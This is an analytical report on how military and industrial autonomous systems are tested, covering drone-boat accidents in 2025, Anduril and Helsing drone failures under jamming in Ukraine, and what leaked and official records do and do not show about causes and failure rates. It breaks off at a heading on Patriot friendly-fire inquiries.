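# Reported Failures of Military and Industrial AI in the Field, and the Gaps in Testing and Oversight They Reveal

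## Edge deployments and how they are checked before use

An edge deployment is an automated system whose software runs on or near the machine it controls, often with a weak link to a control centre or none. The term comes from computer networking, where the edge is the outer end of a network, far from the central data centres. Examples include military drones, drone boats and air-defence batteries, as well as civilian mine trucks without drivers, factory robots and robotaxis (driverless taxis). These machines move, lift or shoot in places where people may be standing, so a software error can do physical harm before anyone in a control room knows about it.

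Autonomy and artificial intelligence are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. Some edge deployments follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Others run on a model, software that learns its behaviour from patterns in training data, and many combine the two. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, long before trained models could recognise images well enough to guide a weapon.

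Targeting support systems gather intelligence and propose or rank targets for people to approve. Strictly speaking, they are not edge deployments, and they don't move anything themselves, but their errors can cause the same harm as a drone's.

### The loop on a drone boat

The small uncrewed boat described in the U.S. Navy's public fact file *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) is an example of an edge deployment. It carries its own computers, and the Navy has bought standard enclosures for it that hold both the computing and the communications equipment.

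An autonomous boat repeats a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting for as long as it runs. Military engineers call this the OODA loop. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains a worked example for an undersea vehicle, and the steps are nearly the same for a surface boat.

Suppose the boat is crossing a harbour mouth at dusk with a fishing vessel ahead. In the observing step, cameras, radar and a satellite-navigation receiver pick up signals, and software converts them to digital form and filters out noise. In the orienting step, the software compares the signals with a stored picture of the world (charts, the boat's own position, the mission settings) and produces a track, which is a record of where the fishing vessel is and which way it is heading. The planning software needs such tracks to work out a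 manoeuvre, at night and in bad weather as much as at noon, according to Ocean News' *Fully Autonomous Surface Vessels*. The planner then compares a few courses and chooses to pass behind the fishing vessel. The software sends commands to the throttle and rudder. If the radio link is up, the boat sends its position and status to its controllers, and the cycle starts again.

On a military boat, the orienting step may also include identifying objects in the camera footage. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* describes a demonstration in which two small firms, MARTAC and Turbine-One, combined drone boats with automatic target recognition.

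People can have different roles in this loop. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. The arrangement can change from hour to hour on the same vessel. The manufacturer L3Harris (2023) advertises vessels that can run with a crew, by remote control or autonomously, so after an accident investigators have to establish which mode the vessel was in.

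The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that delay, noise or bad calibration in one component of the loop can grow into problems in all the later ones, and that a whole system can fail even when every part works. For example, a heading sensor that reads three degrees off will misplace a fishing vessel one kilometre away by about 50 metres. The planner can then work as designed and still steer the boat into the vessel.

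### What the edge changes

Much of this would be true of any automated system. Five things make the edge harder.

Computing power is one constraint. A boat has a fixed amount of electricity, memory and processor time, and developers often shrink a model to fit. The shrunken model differs slightly from the one they measured in the laboratory. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore includes the effects of this compression among the things to evaluate.

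Edge systems can also lose their communication links, because radio contact fades behind hills and over the horizon and, in war, the enemy attacks it. This is a large part of why armed forces want autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons. Buyers therefore most want these systems for conditions in which a human supervisor can do the least to correct them.

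Interference can mislead a system as well as block its signals. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, which a well-designed receiver can usually detect. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal, and the software may keep using a position that is precise but wrong.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that testing uncrewed machines puts lives at risk in a different way from testing crewed ones, and that test safety rules should reflect this. That seems right for the people who would otherwise be on board, but it applies less to people nearby, such as swimmers, miners on foot or a technician within a robot's reach.

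Software updates are perhaps the least obvious of the five. If each boat in a fleet of 100 has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance per day of a mechanical breakdown, one boat stops each day on average, and on more than 99.9 per cent of days no more than five do. Suppose instead that an update has put the same flaw on every boat, and that a certain kind of fog, which covers the whole area one day in a hundred, triggers it. The average is still one boat a day, but all 100 boats stop on the same day.

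### Limits and fallbacks

Four terms describe how engineers try to contain these problems.

*Operating conditions*, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, weather, traffic, signals and interference in which someone has declared a system fit to work. A maker might clear a patrol boat for daylight, waves under one metre and working satellite navigation. These limits matter in practice. Shephard Media reported that rougher seas had caused problems for the autonomy of the US Navy's large prototype vessels. A declared limit helps only if the software or an operator can tell when the boat has crossed it.

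*Lost-link behaviour* is what a machine is designed to do when it loses contact with its controllers. A drone boat might slow down, wait five minutes and then return to the last point where it had a signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition, could keep chasing a target that an operator had selected even after the link dropped, according to Just Security. Under an older Department of Defense rule, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that had lost its link could not pick and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets a more general requirement. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only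 break off.

A *safe state* is the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong. For a mine truck, this could mean being stopped with the brakes on and the engine off. A safe state is harder to find for other machines. A boat with its engine off drifts, possibly into a shipping lane, and a drone in the air cannot stay still with its power off.

An *interlock* is a device or software lock that blocks a dangerous action until set conditions are met. The standard example is the gate in the fence around a factory robot. Opening the gate cuts power to the arm, and the arm cannot restart until someone has closed the gate and pressed a reset button outside the fence.

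### The checks, in order

Makers and buyers normally check these machines in this order: specification, simulation, verification, field trial, operational test and approval before use, then monitoring after release. Some programmes skip steps, merge them or run them in parallel.

A specification sets out what a system must do. Writing one is manageable for hardware but hard for behaviour. The Department of Defense illustrates the difficulty in its guidebook with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. If the specification says the arm shall not touch objects, the arm may not grasp the tool. If it lists the objects the arm shall not touch, it omits any other object the arm might encounter. If it asks only for safe operation, the designer has nothing to build to and the tester has nothing to measure. A human operator would fill in the missing assumptions from common sense,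 but the designers of an autonomous system have to write them down.

Simulation comes next because it is inexpensive and puts no one in danger. Testers can run a virtual boat through far more storms and near-collisions than they could arrange at sea, including the rare and dangerous ones. But simulated sensor data tends to be cleaner than real data, and the guidebook warns that tests with ideal inputs lead people to overestimate a system.

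*Verification* means checking that the system meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a boat whose specification lists buoys, hulls and piers as obstacles may avoid all of them and still hit a floating log. For models, the Department of Defense also requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from the developers. The test set should include conditions unlike those in training.

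In a field trial, developers run the machine outdoors, and in a good trial they look for problems. In January 2026 the boat maker Saronic ran its 24-foot Corsair day and night for a week. According to Marine Link's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026), the company wanted to learn how its vessels perform at and beyond their operating limits, and to find things to improve. The US Navy gathered nearly 10,000 hours of autonomy data on its large prototypes over two years, with a crew on board who could take over. The crew was a sensible precaution, but its presence meant that the trial partly tested the crew as well as the machines.

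An *operational test* is a trial of a near-final system by its intended users in realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the cybersecurity portion may include operators, maintainers, help desk, training and support documents as well as hardware and software. An independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational tests. They are worth running because laboratory scores may be a poor guide to performance in use. CNAS notes that for AI in particular, technical measures of a module or system may not track how well it performs in operation.

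*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and from the decision to field, which weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. The person who decides usually sits outside the test organisation. The paper is about AI agents in military headquarters, but the same division applies to a drone boat. A system can therefore go into service even after testers have done their work properly and reported a serious defect. For some autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The law for civilian machines depends on the type of machine. For example, factory robots come under machinery and workplace-safety law, and robotaxis under road-vehicle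 and traffic law.

The last step is monitoring after release, which leads back to an earlier step. The Department of Defense expects its testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system that is behaving badly, and the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. Testers also look for data drift, a growing mismatch between what the sensors now pick up and the data the model was trained on. When developers change the software, they should repeat old tests to make sure that what used to work still does. This regression testing may be the most important check for a fleet that gets frequent updates.

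### Four questions about a failure

The word "failure" covers a great deal. In Directive 3000.09 the Department of Defense defines it as a loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended, and lists causes that run from human error and coding mistakes to lost communications, jamming, decoys and surprises on the battlefield. A headline about an AI failure could refer to any of them. Four questions help to sort the cases:

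1. What failed? It may have been the model, other software, the data, the hardware, the interface between machine and operator, or the procedure people were following. An out-of-date map is a data failure even if a model reads the map, and retraining the model will not help.
2. Did it fail in a test or in use?
3. Which check should have caught it? A contradiction in the requirements should come to light at specification, while a confusing warning light may only show up when ordinary operators, tired and in a hurry, take part in an operational test.
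4. Who could have stopped the deployment? This could be an operator with a stop button, a test director, a company executive, a regulator or the official who signs the approval. The people who know about a defect are often not the people with the power to halt the programme.

Testing is meant to find failures, so a failure in a test should be interpreted differently from one in the field. Shephard Media reported that Captain Scot Searles, who managed the US Navy's programme for uncrewed vessels, described one goal of prototyping as putting the vessel in as many diverse situations as possible to find its boundaries. A system may therefore have many test failures because its tests were demanding, or few because they were easy. A test failure is more worrying if it recurs after a supposed fix, happens well inside the declared operating conditions, injures someone, or remains unresolved when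 officials approve the system.

A failure in service is evidence about the checks as well as the machine. Either no check covered the problem, a check covered it but missed it, or somebody knew and accepted the risk. Richard and colleagues give one reason why good tests can still miss problems. Each test uses a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, with particular sampled points and measures, and the results support a claim about service only as far as each of these matches real use.

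The line between fielding and testing is not always clear. Directive 3000.09 treats fielding as operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. Yet the U.S. Navy awarded a production contract for the GARC in July 2024 and in August 2025 was still describing its work with the boat as experimenting. Robotaxi companies also blur the line when they carry members of the public during a trial.

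What outsiders can learn about these deployments depends on who documented them. Journalists obtain leaked test records, which can be detailed but seldom include the full test plan. Military inquiries reconstruct single events in depth, but governments may keep parts of the inquiries secret. Safety regulators and recall notices cover what the law requires companies to report. Incident databases mostly collect what others have already published. Auditors examine whether an agency carried out its checks, and statisticians can estimate how much testing is needed to find a fault of a given rarity. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are probably the least complete part of the record, because a crew that avoids a collision can continue without reporting it unless a rule requires a report.

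## Press reports and leaked test records on military drones and drone boats

In 2025 journalists obtained videos, internal reports and eyewitness accounts of several failed tests of American drone boats. At the time, the Pentagon was working to meet the deadline for Replicator, a $1 billion programme launched in August 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who oversaw the start of the programme, later wrote its history with her speechwriter, Sherman. *Move Fast and Scale* lists feedback and repeated improvement among the programme's lessons.

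Three of the failures happened at sea, and press accounts tend to conflate them because the same few companies are involved. In May, boats running software from Anduril, a start-up that makes drones and the software that controls them, stopped in the water. In June, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies and running software from L3Harris capsized the boat that was towing it. In July, a BlackSea boat ran over a stationary boat built by Saronic.

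### The tow in Channel Islands Harbor

The June accident is the best documented. The journalist Katrina Manson reconstructs it in her book *Project Maven* (2026), and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. The accident happened at Channel Islands Harbor Marina in California, a mile north of the naval base at Port Hueneme, and involved GARCs, the small uncrewed craft discussed in the previous section. Replicator staff wanted to test the two autonomy packages available for the GARC, one from L3Harris and one from Anduril.

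Crews in support boats were towing the GARCs out to open water. The GARCs had their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, and a software interlock should have kept that mode off until they were well out to sea. Then an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the interlock on one boat, which was running L3Harris's software. Its autonomy mode came on and it lurched forward.

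In that mode the software had to keep the boat at least 80 metres from every other object. A tow rope in a marina is normally much shorter than that, so the software was probably violating this rule from the start and trying to move the boat away, but the rope held. The boat alternately sped up and slowed down and swung in arcs across the towboat's bow, roughly as one would expect of a boat pulling hard on a fixed line. The towboat capsized, and its captain, who had never had any means of controlling the drone boat, went into the water.

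The GARC then turned round and came towards him at speed. Manson writes that the reason remains unclear. Perhaps no heading satisfied the rule because docks and other boats also lay within 80 metres, but this is a guess. A second towboat captain put his vessel between the man and the drone, and the crew of a third vessel pulled him out. About three minutes had passed since the boat first moved.

These details became public slowly. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, published about a week after the accident, gave the time as 3.28 p.m. on 23 June and quoted a Navy command that blamed an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy command's spokespeople did not answer when asked whether the engine signal came from a person or a technical malfunction, and they would not confirm that the boat was a GARC. Manson's book was the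 source for the operator on the dock, the interlock and the name of the software company.

The two versions still don't fully fit together, because releasing an interlock should only permit a dangerous action, and something else should have to start it. Either one message both released the interlock and started the action, or the boat was already set to enter autonomy mode as soon as the interlock opened. In both cases, the engine needed only a radio message to start, and somebody could send that message by accident.

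The interlock, the operator's interface and the towing procedure failed, so this was hardly a failure of artificial intelligence in the usual sense. The software did not misread a camera image, and its avoidance rule may have worked exactly as written, but in a setting its programmers never intended. A hazard review before the test should have covered what would happen if autonomy came on during a tow. Engineers could also have checked the interlock easily by sending the wrong command to a boat on a trailer.

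The Navy command halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding procedures. According to Manson, engineers also fitted the boats with a physical button that blocks such accidental commands and made them prominently display their current mode. Competing companies would begin to share safety lessons. The button is an improvement because a mistaken message from the dock can no longer take effect on its own. None of the fixes Manson lists lets a towboat captain stop the engine.

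L3Harris replied that the operator who caused the problem was not its employee, and that its software had shown it could control craft and equipment from different manufacturers. Who employed the operator matters for blame, but it doesn't explain why the system accepted the message.

### The collision in July

Reuters obtained videos of a Navy test off California in July 2025 and published its account on 20 August. One drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit it on the starboard side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two sources verified the videos for Reuters, which also matched the coastline and the hull number, GARC-096, with other images. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat rode up on a wave just before impact and appeared to continue on its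 course. Judging by their appearance, the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea GARC.

Saronic's boat stalled, and BlackSea's hit it. The collision looks like the more serious failure, because a stationary vessel is about the simplest obstacle for collision-avoidance software. But BlackSea's boat, a GARC, can run autonomously or by remote control, and neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive reports which mode it was in. The possible causes need quite different repairs. If a person was steering, the cause may have been a poor camera view or a slow link. If software was steering, either its sensors missed a low hull among the waves or its planner failed to act on what they detected.

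Reuters also reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million since the July collision. Reuters says only that L3Harris supplied software for some of the vessels, and Manson links the company to the June accident. Neither establishes that L3Harris's software was driving the boat in the video.

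One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), which its editors created a year after the June accident, applies that explanation only to the June accident. It lists BlackSea as a developer but omits L3Harris.

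### The boats that stopped in May

The May failure was the last to become public, in a *Wall Street Journal* article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues on 27 November 2025. According to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The boats were running Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many machines at once. They drifted in the way of other vessels, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

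In the routine report that followed, four sailors complained of safety violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril's representatives. They warned that unless the software configuration was corrected immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy told the *Journal* that it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril said in a company blog post that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats in, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said that an autonomous boat had correctly stopped after receiving a faulty command, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since software that gets a command it can't interpret probably ought to stop the boat. But idling is a poor safe state for a boat, as the previous section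 noted, and it is worse when a dozen boats do it together among other traffic. As in the shared-update example, one fault affected the whole fleet on the same night. A simulation with 30 boats and some malformed commands might have exposed it. Luckey's defence also doesn't explain where the faulty command came from. If Lattice generated it, the system failed even though stopping was the correct response.

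### Who stopped, and who kept buying

The Defense Innovation Unit used its authority to pause a contract. The Navy's acquisition office for uncrewed vessels was in trouble for several reasons, and the two accidents do not explain all of it. The Navy had dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. Reuters' sources said the office was under review after a series of setbacks. In July, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg questioned Navy officials about whether some of the office's purchases were worth the money.

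The Navy kept buying drone boats. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month. Congress had just voted almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels, and The Maritime Executive reports that $174 million of this was for an autonomy test centre. By February 2026 the Navy had bought several hundred GARCs, according to Defense One (2026). Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline, far short of the thousands planned. Manson writes that at the time of the June accident, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

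Novelly (2026), in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, reports that a Saronic vessel has since rescued a helicopter crew. About seven weeks later, Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reported that the Navy had confirmed using a drone boat in a live-fire exercise, a step that Replicator's creators had held back from a year before.

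### Crashes at Eglin and Hohenfels

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry a camera or a warhead, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The test was meant to show whether the drone could take flight after being dropped and conduct surveillance, but it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Air Force test summary that includes both crashes.

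The report gives no cause. A drone dropped from a plane has to unfold its wings, start its motor and level out, and from the ground a jammed hinge would look much the same as an autopilot bug. Later retellings were less careful, and TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation* cites Reuters as saying that control-system failures brought the drones down. Anduril's published reply describes a different fault, which doesn't explain a nosedive. During an Altius trial, routine checks found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, and the drone flew two days later.

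The Pentagon made a further Altius contract public on the day of the demonstration. It was worth as much as $50 million and included some testing and training. Officials negotiate such contracts over months, so the timing alone does not show that they disregarded the crashes, and the Reuters report does not indicate that the people who signed this one knew of them. The purchase is a fair example of how removed buying decisions can be from testing.

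The problems reported with Anduril's Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter drone, were ordinary engineering problems. A video posted in January 2025 on an Army veteran's Instagram account showed one spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers. Reuters traced the footage to a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. A spokesman for the 10th Mountain Division, which took part in the exercise, said the drone had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

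Autonomy seems to have played no part in the engine damage that the Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, suffered in August 2025, before a planned Air Force test flight. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reports that a nail was found after a ground run. The Air Force's chief of staff said in July 2026 that the jet had fired a live missile, which locked on to and tracked its target, according to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026).

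The Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, crashed in Oregon in the same month as the engine damage and started a 22-acre fire. The published accounts do not give a cause for the crash, so outsiders cannot tell whether its guidance software contributed. Luckey called the complaint absurd, saying the fire covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site. If both numbers are right, the site covers about 11 million acres, roughly a sixth of Oregon. He may have been counting airspace or misplaced a decimal point.

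### How jamming defeats a drone

The most serious reports about Anduril's aircraft come from Ukraine and concern jamming. A drone typically depends on radio signals for navigation and control, and an enemy can interfere with either.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time at which its signal left, and a receiver calculates its position from the delays of at least four signals. The signals are extremely weak on arrival because the satellites are some 20,000 kilometres up and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A GPS satellite's signal towards the Earth is about as strong as that of a 500-watt transmitter radiating equally in every direction. A 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres from a drone, with nothing in between, has a fiftieth of that power but is 2,000 times closer, so its signal at the drone is about 80,000 times stronger (2,000² ÷ 50). Receivers can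 pick a satellite's signal out of noise thousands of times stronger, but 80,000 times is too much for an ordinary receiver.

Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Small errors in these sensors add up, and after some minutes the estimate from a cheap set may be off by hundreds of metres. That could still be accurate enough to get a reconnaissance drone home, but not to hit a truck with a warhead.

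The control link carries the operator's commands to the drone, and a return channel carries back video and status reports. A jammer's signal competes with the operator's at the drone. If both transmit at equal power, with the operator 20 kilometres behind the drone and the jammer 5 kilometres ahead, the jammer's signal is 16 times stronger there. This advantage grows as the drone approaches its target, where the operator's corrections matter most. Designers can make the link hop rapidly between frequencies or use directional antennas, but jammers then adapt. If the link is lost, the drone's response depends on what it is programmed to do, known as its lost-link behaviour.

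Ukraine turned to AI guidance because a drone that recognises its target with its own camera needs neither signal for the last stretch of flight. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that in late 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made systems of this kind, but on only a small proportion of its drones. In these cases, a lack of working autonomy may therefore have caused more failures than autonomy did.

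### Altius and Ghost in Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers who used it. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, said that everyone had problems with jamming at the time and that the company had dealt with them, as shown by the redesigned Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023.

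About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. That article relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Nghệ An, drawing on the same reporting, identifies the users as the SBU's Alpha unit, whose targets include command posts and jamming stations. Such a unit would face more jamming than most, so its results may understate how well the drone performs elsewhere.

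Some evidence suggests that Altius drones have worked in combat. Luckey said in March 2025 that they had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Charter 97's *Ukraine Used The Powerful Altius 600M Drone In A Night Combat Mission* (2025) reports on photographs that Anduril released of a night strike, but these cover only one mission and don't show how often the drones missed on others. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones. This carries some weight, although the ministry had itself arranged a £30 million delivery of them for use in the Black Sea.

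Ukraine's armed forces would not comment on how the equipment performs, citing secrecy laws. The Kyiv Independent found that such secrecy, together with energetic publicity, makes it hard to judge the effect of Western drones, and that most available reports are unfavourable.

### Is failure part of the method?

Anduril responded to the press reports by saying that its failures are a deliberate part of testing, according to Martin Chomsky's summary of the company's post in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that "we do fail … a lot". It said journalists had picked out a few setbacks and stripped them of context, and argued that events that bring together systems from many companies are the right place for problems to surface.

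This is right as a general claim about testing, and history offers some support. The Daily Wire notes that the Thor missile exploded just above its launch pad in 1957 and that the CORONA spy satellites failed a dozen times before one returned film. But people remember these programmes because they eventually worked, and such a list would leave out a weapon that failed just as often in its early tests and was then cancelled.

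The argument works well for some of the cases. The nail isn't a reason to think much worse of the Fury. The Altius crashes at Eglin were also test failures, and would become more worrying only if they recurred after a fix. The argument is weaker for the boats that stopped in May. The sailors warned of a danger to life if nobody corrected the software configuration, and complained that Anduril's representatives had given misleading guidance. A test is a sound way to learn only if the people exposed to the machine are reasonably safe and accurately informed about it.

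Anduril's argument that failures help it improve its designs is weakest for Ukraine. The company concedes that Altius and Ghost struggled there early on, under jamming that left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. But Ukraine's security service, the SBU, was attacking targets in a war, with a drone that Anduril has described as battle-ready, and was not running a development trial. Jamming was normal at the front by 2023, and an operational test against Russian-style jamming before the drones were shipped should have shown the problem. Some American makers have since admitted that they underestimated how intense and unpredictable the jamming would be.

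Anduril was not the only company with such problems, and an army short of weapons may reasonably take an unproven drone over none. The Ghost is a decent example of the learning that Anduril describes, since the company redesigned it on Ukrainian advice and says that the new version met US government standards in electronic-warfare tests. There is less published evidence of a comparable repair to the Altius. Anduril likes to cite the view that a solution that is 85 per cent right today beats a perfect one that comes too late. That may be true, but most buyers would not take this to describe a drone that misses six times out of seven.

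In the newest results for the Altius, Taiwan's army fired the 600M, the attack version, at targets at sea for the first time in June 2026 and achieved a 100 per cent hit rate, according to ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026). Lariosa (2026), in *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets*, counts at least three launchers in the exercise with four drones each. Neither report gives the number of shots or mentions any jamming. Even twelve hits from twelve shots would be compatible with a true hit rate below 80 per cent. The firing is good evidence that the drone can find and strike a target at sea in suitable conditions, which the Eglin crashes might have led people to doubt. But a firing without jamming doesn't address the SBU's complaint about lost links.

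### Failures reported in 2026

Anduril's problems have attracted the most attention, but other makers have had similar ones. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a leaked presentation, dated 20 November 2025, from a unit in Germany's defence ministry about the HX-2, a strike drone from the German start-up Helsing that Ukraine was trying out near the front. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), the drones had trouble taking off, some of the AI components for autonomous control were missing, and jamming cut their links to human operators. Ukraine paused further orders, and Germany, which pays for the drones, did not plan to order more until Ukraine showed interest.

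The Ukrainian outlet Espreso reports more details from the presentation. Only 25 per cent of the HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, and three sources attributed the trouble to the catapult. The drones were also missing some of the software they should have had for recognising targets by camera and guiding themselves in mid-flight and on the final approach. Unlike the catapult trouble, which is mechanical, this is a failure of delivery. It is directly relevant to the jamming because a drone without final guidance still needs its operator.

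Helsing disputed the figures, said it did not know of the presentation, and pointed to trials in October with the German and British militaries in which the drone hit nearly 100 per cent of its targets. The two percentages may be compatible, because one measures launches and the other measures hits, perhaps only among drones that got into the air. If a quarter of the drones launch and all of those hit, the hit rate among launched drones is 100 per cent, even though three-quarters failed to launch.

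Ukrainian troops stopped using the AtlasPro, a reconnaissance drone, according to Defence Blog's *Ukrainian troops halt use of AtlasPro recon drones*. Its maker, Atlas Aerospace, had advertised "true jamming protection" on the basis of field tests in Ukraine, and explained that a pilot could fly the drone by hand without GPS and not lose it. But flying by hand requires a control link, which an enemy can also jam, and the explanation does not cover that.

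General Atomics published the fullest explanation of a failure in 2026. On 6 April its YFQ-42A, a large uncrewed jet being developed to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If they are wrong, it will push the nose up or down by the wrong amount when the aircraft is low and slow. Engineers knew about this kind of software failure long before machine learning, and comparing the calculated values with the aircraft's measured weight and balance might have caught it on the ground. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights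 after mishap* (2026) reports that the company and the Air Force investigated together, and that flights resumed after a software change and a pause of nearly seven weeks.

### What leaks establish and what they omit

A leaked record is often strong evidence that an event happened, because sailors and test staff write follow-up reports for their colleagues, usually before anyone is thinking about the press. In July 2025 the Navy would not confirm that a GARC had capsized the towboat, and without anonymous sources the drone boat's identity might have stayed unknown for much longer. Leaks can also preserve disagreement. An official summary of the May exercise might well have recorded a software fault and its fix but left out that four sailors thought somebody could have died.

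Leaks provide much weaker evidence about causes. The Eglin summary, as Reuters reports it, describes how the drones fell but not why. The person who explained the June and July accidents to Reuters covered both in one sentence. The June accident had a safety investigation, but outsiders know of its findings only from a few lines in a book. Much of the *Journal*'s reporting has also circulated through summaries and translations, which can introduce details such as the supposed control-system failure at Eglin.

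People who leak information have their own motives. Anduril said that the stories about it had "clearly" come from competitors, and its chief executive told Semafor that established contractors were fighting dirty. That may be true of some sources, but it would affect which failures were reported more than whether they happened, and Anduril confirmed several of them in its own post. Companies also choose what to publicize. When Lattice worked as intended in a 2026 naval exercise, the public learned of it from a press release, published in Seapower as *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). Readers cannot work out a failure rate when they see mostly leaked failures and announced successes.

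Almost none of the accounts give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Prior told Reuters that the Altius crashes were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, and that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours. That could mean 500 four-hour flights or 4,000 half-hour flights, and the figure doesn't include how many ended in a crash. The thousands of tests in Anduril's post cover the whole company, so a buyer can't use them to judge one drone. It is also hard to believe both that the company fails a lot and that the published failures are isolated, because if failures are common, the press has probably found only a few of them.

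The Ghost X comes closest to having a flight total from which to calculate a failure rate. Anduril says that one Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, and that 13 units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. One known crash in several hundred flights would be respectable for a small military drone. But the company does not say how many other flights ended badly, or whether the nearly 400 sorties include the practice run at Hohenfels. It also says that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without the drone, but does not explain what it measured. Defense Tech Signals' newsletter *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, whose writer had talked to users of Anduril's systems, argued that the quarrel over individual failures missed the point and that the company's growth and incentives deserved more attention. That complaint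 is reasonable, but a buyer would still want the failure rate. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

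## Official inquiries into air-defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

Official reports on the Patriot, an American air-defence system, give a rough count of the system's chances to make a mistake, which the public record on the Altius lacks. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew launches missiles at those that look like threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

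### The Tornado over Kuwait

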